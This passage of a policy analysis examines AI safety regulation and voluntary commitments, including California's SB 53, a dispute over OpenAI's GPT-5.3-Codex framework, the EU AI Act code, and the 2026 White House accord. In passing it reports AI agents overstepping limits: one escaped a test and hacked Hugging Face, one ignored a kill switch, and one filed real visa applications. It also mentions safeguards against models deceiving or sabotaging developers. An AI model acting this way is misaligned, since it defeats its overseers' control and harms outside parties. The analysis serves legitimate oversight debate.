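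The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for unreleased weights and risks from internal use. But the company has to describe only how it "approaches" each one. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for these plans, and the final law kept that design. The Legislature therefore required companies to keep their promises without setting standards for what they promise.

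The law also addresses the missing safety documents of 2025. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

xAI's successor released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 without a system card. The release broke the law if the company was large enough, the model crossed the computing threshold and no other document supplied the required information. The public record doesn't show whether those conditions were met, and the state has not announced a case.

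Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Smaller frontier developers may not make such statements about catastrophic risk. A company that fails to provide a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a banned statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million during negotiations over the bill, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. A single $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law treats as large.

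Staff may be the most important source of evidence. If the framework promises a test, skipping it is now a violation, so the attorney general has a rule to apply when an employee reports it. A company can't retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation to the attorney general with reasonable cause. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

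The state's rules on reporting incidents are much weaker. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The Hugging Face break-in, in which an AI agent escaped a test and hacked the company, did not meet the definition, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

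California is investigating the break-in anyway. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about it and other cybersecurity risks. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), refers to "California laws" in general and does not mention SB 53. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, that it looked forward to providing the information and had since strengthened its safeguards.

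### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul promises, accused the company of breaking its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

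The dispute began when OpenAI, as a precaution, treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had treated that way. OpenAI explained in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold for hacking ability, but could not rule it out. The High rating triggers a list of safeguards.

The framework lists the risks in one column of a table and the required safeguards in the next. In the safeguards column, OpenAI wrote that a High cybersecurity rating requires strong safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and it included no other condition. Such safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

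The risks column describes a model that could get around OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI reads this phrase as a condition on the safeguards too, so in its view a model with strong hacking skills but little autonomy doesn't need them. The company conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to make its meaning clearer in future versions.

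The Midas Project's reading seems more natural. The framework limits the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal use, so OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy in the same column, but it did not. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. In OpenAI's favor, the risks column explains why the safeguards exist, and it would be odd to require them where that risk was absent.

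Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model lacked this autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led the world on measures of autonomous work.

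According to the system card, CAISI found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But CAISI's experts were involved in the work, so this doesn't prove that the model could run an attack alone. OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure this properly.

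If the safeguards were required, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it had them. It monitored internal use of its coding models but reviewed that activity only afterward. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for the formal report its framework requires on such safeguards. The case therefore depends almost entirely on how a court would read one table.

SB 53 has an exception for statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable under the circumstances. The exception protects OpenAI if its claim to have followed the framework turns out to be wrong, but it does not apply to the separate offense of failing to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might not be a complete defense. Courts often read unclear contract wording against the party that wrote it, but no court appears to have decided whether to do the same with a safety framework.

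The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, no public finding or penalty appears to have followed. Bonta's announced investigation is about the Hugging Face break-in, which involved other OpenAI models. That incident showed that a model under internal testing can do real damage, which is the danger the disputed safeguards address, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its framework in February.

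### How to weaken a framework legally

OpenAI could probably have avoided the complaint with a short amendment to its framework. SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law doesn't require the justification to be good or an official to approve it. If OpenAI had made autonomy an explicit condition in a new version published before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have broken no promise, even with the same model and safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summarized the law as requiring companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed".

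Anthropic replaced its framework this way when it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and it published its reasons. On its face, SB 53 permits that. In such a case, the law lets outsiders compare the two versions and read the explanation, which is better than discovering, as the Midas Project did in 2025, that a company has quietly deleted its commitments from a web page. The 30-day period leaves a small gap, since a company could change its practice and the public could be reading the old rules for almost a month.

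Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check redactions that readers had to take on trust.

What the state can enforce may also depend on which document a company uses to comply with SB 53. If OpenAI's official framework under the law is now its separate Frontier Governance Framework, the company could argue that the state can no longer penalize it for departing from its Preparedness Framework. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents.

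### California's audit laws and New York's RAISE Act

SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't make them hire anyone to check that they follow their frameworks. Two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed on September 9, 2026, begin to build a supply of auditors who could do this checking. Neither requires companies to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

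AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or carry out an audit of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law must first register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they must keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, called independent verification organizations, for auditors that can demonstrate expertise in AI risk.

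Companies still have some reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the company's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. How much weight courts will give the audit isn't clear. Companies would presumably still choose and pay their auditors, which was the weakness in Gujarat.

Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher safety bill two years earlier, signed an order on September 18 to speed up both laws. He also asked state agencies to recommend stronger measures by November 16, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). These include placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, verifying the frameworks that SB 53 requires and making companies report incidents like the recent hacks. If California adopted the verification measure, an outsider would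 check whether a company follows its framework before anyone has accused it of a violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the Californian law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies, with staff whose regular job is to read their filings. Illinois has a similar law, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

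All of these state laws are vulnerable to federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and Trump's December 2025 order directed federal authorities to challenge certain state AI laws.

### What signing the European code does

The European Union wrote the duties into law first, then offered companies a voluntary way to meet them. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, must test their models, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattack. These duties are close to what the companies promised the White House and at Seoul.

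The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on July 10, 2025, sets out measures for meeting these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, and the code is a way to demonstrate compliance but doesn't replace the law.

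Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to show that it obeys the Act, but not an exemption from it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to meet the Act's requirements by other means. Regulators can't fine a signatory just for departing from the code, but a signatory that does so loses its easiest defense. A developer also can't avoid the safety duties by releasing its model's weights. Open models are exempt from some of the documentation rules, but not if they pose systemic risk. Mistral never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but if it has a systemic-risk model, it has safety duties under the Act anyway.

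The duties began on August 2, 2025, although models already on the market got extra time to comply. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

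On August 29, 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that this number belongs to the requests about training data.

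The Commission has not named the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has reportedly confirmed that the developers of some of the world's most advanced models received requests. That description fits OpenAI and Anthropic but does not confirm that they received requests. A request also doesn't imply a violation.

Companies that give incorrect or misleading answers can be fined. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. No American tester has that right. It's too early to tell how well the AI Office will use it, and the office will need staff who know how to test models.

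### Does enforcement teach companies to promise less?

The laws leave different amounts of room for a company to protect itself by promising less.

| Law | What it can penalize | Who enforces it | Does promising less help the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Misleading claims and unfair practices | FTC | Yes for deception, no for unfairness |
| State consumer laws | Much the same, with variations | Mainly state attorneys general | Mostly as above |
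| SB 53 | Breaking the company's own framework, false statements, missing documents | California attorney general | Partly, since it must cover ten subjects but sets its own standards |
| EU AI Act | Failing to meet duties set by law | AI Office | Very little |

The worry about SB 53 is that companies will promise less once their frameworks are enforceable. Their lawyers will want to read every sentence, and they will prefer "we may" to "we will". Something similar happened with privacy policies, which California has required websites to post and follow since 2004. Companies complied with long documents that reserve broad rights to use people's data and that hardly anyone reads.

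The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is some evidence that the same thing is happening with AI. OpenAI responded by promising a clearer framework, which will require the disputed safeguards in fewer situations. The complaint may therefore have led OpenAI to draft more carefully but not to add any safeguards. Anthropic's rewrite also came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, although Anthropic gave other reasons for it.

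But much of the vagueness predates the law. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee* (2025) examined what OpenAI's framework permits, rather than what it claims, and concluded that reducing AI risks requires stronger governance than self-regulation. The paper came out on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, so it analyzed a document that no state could yet enforce. Before the law existed, xAI wrote that it "may utilize" its thresholds, and Google DeepMind softened its pause pledge. Competition and the approach of dangerous capabilities explain those changes better than fear of enforcement by the California attorney general.

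Vague drafting also harms the public less than the argument implies. A precise promise that a company can ignore without consequence isn't clearly better than a modest one it has to keep. Losing detailed frameworks would still do some harm, because they let researchers find mistakes and rivals copy good ideas even when nobody enforces them. If companies keep an ambitious policy for publicity and a minimal one for regulators, as the separate compliance documents now allow, readers will have to work out which one staff follow.

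A legal minimum would deal with most of this. For example, California could require every framework to name the tests a company runs before release and the result that would stop the release, while leaving companies free to promise more. The European duties already work somewhat like this. Without such a minimum, larger fines, such as a return to the original $10 million maximum, would give companies more reason to follow their frameworks but also more reason to promise less in them.

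## Can the September 2026 White House accord be checked?

The accord can be checked only in small part. Six companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026, promising to monitor their models and to hire outsiders to check that the monitoring works. By the end of January 2027, the public should be able to see whether the companies have announced some of what they promised. But they don't have to publish any audit, and the accord has no penalty for failing one.

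### How federal pressure returned

For more than a year after Trump took office, the White House left AI developers alone because it saw AI as a race, mainly with China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. That changed when new models, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, became very good at finding security flaws. By May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). Trump signed his voluntary testing order in June without a public ceremony (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026)).

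Members of Congress wanted more, especially after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. One bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. Senator Mark Warner proposed making companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release (Office of Rep. Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*). Neither has become law.

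In September OpenAI paused testing after an agent failed to respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and rivals including Elon Musk called for slower development, Trump dismissed their concerns as a "sick conspiracy". But a week before the signing, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had refused to let the government become a liability shield for AI companies.

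Trump still opposed federal legislation, so the companies had less reason to fear a new law than in 2023. Lawsuits and existing regulators were a bigger worry.

### The four layers

The accord's full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Executives signed for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but did not sign the accord.

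The text fits on a single page. Each company that develops and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work as intended and whether staff fix the problems they find.
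3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Banks and other regulated businesses already use similar arrangements, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. The first layer also fixes a weakness of the 2023 promises on red-teaming and reporting, which applied only to public releases. The accord covers models while companies are testing them, which is when most of the incidents in the summer of 2026 happened.

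The fourth layer, a board committee that hears directly from the safety team, could matter too. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had ignored them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The committee lets such warnings reach the board without going through executives who want to release a product. But the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do with a serious warning.

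The accord has other, larger gaps. According to the National Law Review, it includes no penalties, no supervising agency, no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, no testing methods and no requirement to publish results. Nobody has defined "robust" controls either. The third layer accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, so a company could satisfy the text without any outsider testing its models.

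An auditor could check containment against concrete standards. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures came from faulty testing environments, and that companies could have prevented them by following years-old cybersecurity standards. If that's right, a competent auditor could have found the weaknesses beforehand by comparing the test setup with those standards. Auditors have no comparable standard for judging whether a model is aligned.

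### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. On December 3 the six companies met administration officials and agreed on the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What outsiders will be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whatever the company announces |
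| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if someone discloses it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether it met, if the company reports it |

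Only the roadmap has to be public. The commitment to a board review is also weaker than the others, because the companies promise only that they "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026).

The first board review will probably come too early to show whether a company's controls work. It falls on January 31, the same day the company's minimum standards are due, and an auditor hired on December 31 would have had only a month to learn how the company works. The committee could confirm that a team and an auditor exist, but little else.

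The accord sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time, sign a long contract and comply with the accord for years without receiving a finding. Companies do not have to publish an audit or tell the government about a bad one, and the accord sets no consequence for missing a deadline.

The description of the auditor's job has also changed. In September, the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls operate as intended. In December, the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is continuous work that a company would normally do itself, and an auditor who helps run it shouldn't also judge how well it works. The December wording may just be loose drafting, but the contracts will have to specify the auditor's role, and the public may never see them.

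### How it compares with the 2023 commitments

In their 2025 scoring study, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, fit each company's role and allow public verification.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who does the checking. The 2023 commitments asked companies to test their models but named no one to confirm that they had, whereas the accord gives that job to an internal team and an outside auditor. The December deadlines also make the accord easier to check. But the accord is often vaguer about safety itself. The 2023 text listed risks to test for, such as self-replication, while the accord leaves the choice of tests to the companies. It also asks them to "empower" an internal team, a verb used in the vaguest of the 2023 commitments.

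Some companies that signed the 2023 text hardly develop models. The accord fits its signatories better, but it still makes the same demands of very different businesses. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and both it and Meta have released open models. A company can monitor a model that runs on its own servers, but not a copy that a customer has downloaded. The accord doesn't explain what controls during deployment would mean for downloaded copies.

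The accord is a step backward for public verification. In 2023 companies promised to publish a report on each significant new release, which is why outsiders noticed the missing system cards in 2025. The accord includes no such promise. The 2023 promises still stand, because the accord isn't a regulation that would replace them, but scoring companies on the accord alone would mostly mean counting their announcements.

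Wang and colleagues recommend a six-month progress report, which would be due at the end of March 2027, but the agreed deadlines do not include one.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its demand for incident reports

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, on October 4 (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Scott Kupor, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and senior defense official Emil Michael. Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027, just after the accord's last deadline.

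Its first action was a response to an incident that Anthropic itself reported. One of the company's models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them.

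According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the task force then told AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over them. Stan reported that the task force's leaders warned they would not accept late notice, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". The task force also described reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relayed an Axios report.

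The demand doesn't appear to have a legal basis of its own. The task force seems to have cited no statute, and it didn't specify how it would check compliance or what the penalty would be. When it adopted its charter on October 15, its members discussed no new laws or rules. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. On October 17 Clayton described mandatory reporting as still under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). National reporting standards were still being developed when the task force met on November 12 (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

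Bills in Congress would require incident reports, but none has passed (Tam, *United States*). California does require them, though its definition of a critical incident would probably exclude the visa applications. A president can sometimes require reporting without a new law, as Biden did under the Defense Production Act, but Trump doesn't seem to have used that act here.

A company could still be unwise to ignore the demand, because the government blocked two Anthropic models in June and the head of the FTC helps run the task force. But this pressure depends on what officials choose to do, and the next administration could drop it without repealing anything.

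The voluntary federal practices are more careful than the demand. They define a control incident as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and so compromises the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The practices also cover near misses and ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that staff can't alter, and analyze the causes. An auditor could use these records to check whether a company's controls had worked.

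Immediate reporting won't help much if a company is slow to notice an incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the company knew, as it did in OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. A company that rarely searched its logs could still comply with a duty to report on discovery.

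Companies also have a reason to keep reports vague. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other developers. The task force has considered legal relief, but accounts differ on who would get it. According to Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper relaying Bloomberg, officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for organizations that suffer AI-driven attacks. CNA's account of the November 12 meeting fits Geller's better, because it describes help for critical infrastructure providers. If Geller is right, a developer whose model hacks someone would get no legal relief for reporting it.

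### Who should do the checking?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He argued that the models' complexity makes them very hard for outsiders to examine. That is a fair point about government inspectors, but it applies equally to the external auditors the accord relies on. Clayton has sounded tougher, telling an interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat".

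The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the best case for the accord's flexibility. It argues that detailed rules can go out of date quickly, while audits can adapt to new models and find flaws before they hurt anyone. Cato approves of letting companies choose their own auditors without government licensing. It also argues that public promises give the FTC something to enforce, and that audits would help courts tell a reckless company from an unlucky one.

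The enforcement argument is stronger for the December promises than for the September ones, because a company's statement that it has hired an auditor is either true or false. But Cato's claim that audits will reassure the public assumes that the public learns the results. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them, as polluting plants did in Gujarat.

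Cato points out that nobody has specified what the government may do to a company that breaks the accord, or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. It fears that this gives the executive branch wide latitude to punish companies with little justification. Clearer penalties would therefore protect the companies as well as the public.

Others want auditors to answer to someone besides the company they audit. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license and oversee the auditors. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, says voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants mandatory reporting, with the power to investigate serious incidents (LawAI). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability and regulation.

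Amodei, one of the signatories, proposed going further on November 30, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under his proposed law, independent evaluators would work inside companies with "employee-like access" and the government could block unsafe models. An evaluator with that access could see whether staff had skipped a test. It is unclear whether the accord's auditors could.

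The accord has also raised the worry that today's leading companies are writing the rules for everyone. The six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text allows its steps to become law later. Cato points out that smaller companies would then have to follow rules they had no say in. The accord costs smaller companies nothing for now, and Clayton has suggested that more companies could join, according to Shorouk News. The risk will grow if Congress or the courts adopt the signatories' standards as the test of reasonable care. For example, requiring every developer to have a board committee and an outside auditor would be a minor expense for Google but a serious one for a startup.

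### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

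The Paris Call is therefore harder to check than the White House accord, which at least has dates and a named role for an auditor. However, the Paris Call includes a promise to share alerts, which the accord does not. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, so they have promised to hire an auditor by the end of December and to warn others about serious incidents. There is no legal penalty for breaking either promise.

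The British-backed Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. They set out ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). An auditor would find it much harder to check whether a company has followed a principle like that than whether it has met a deadline.
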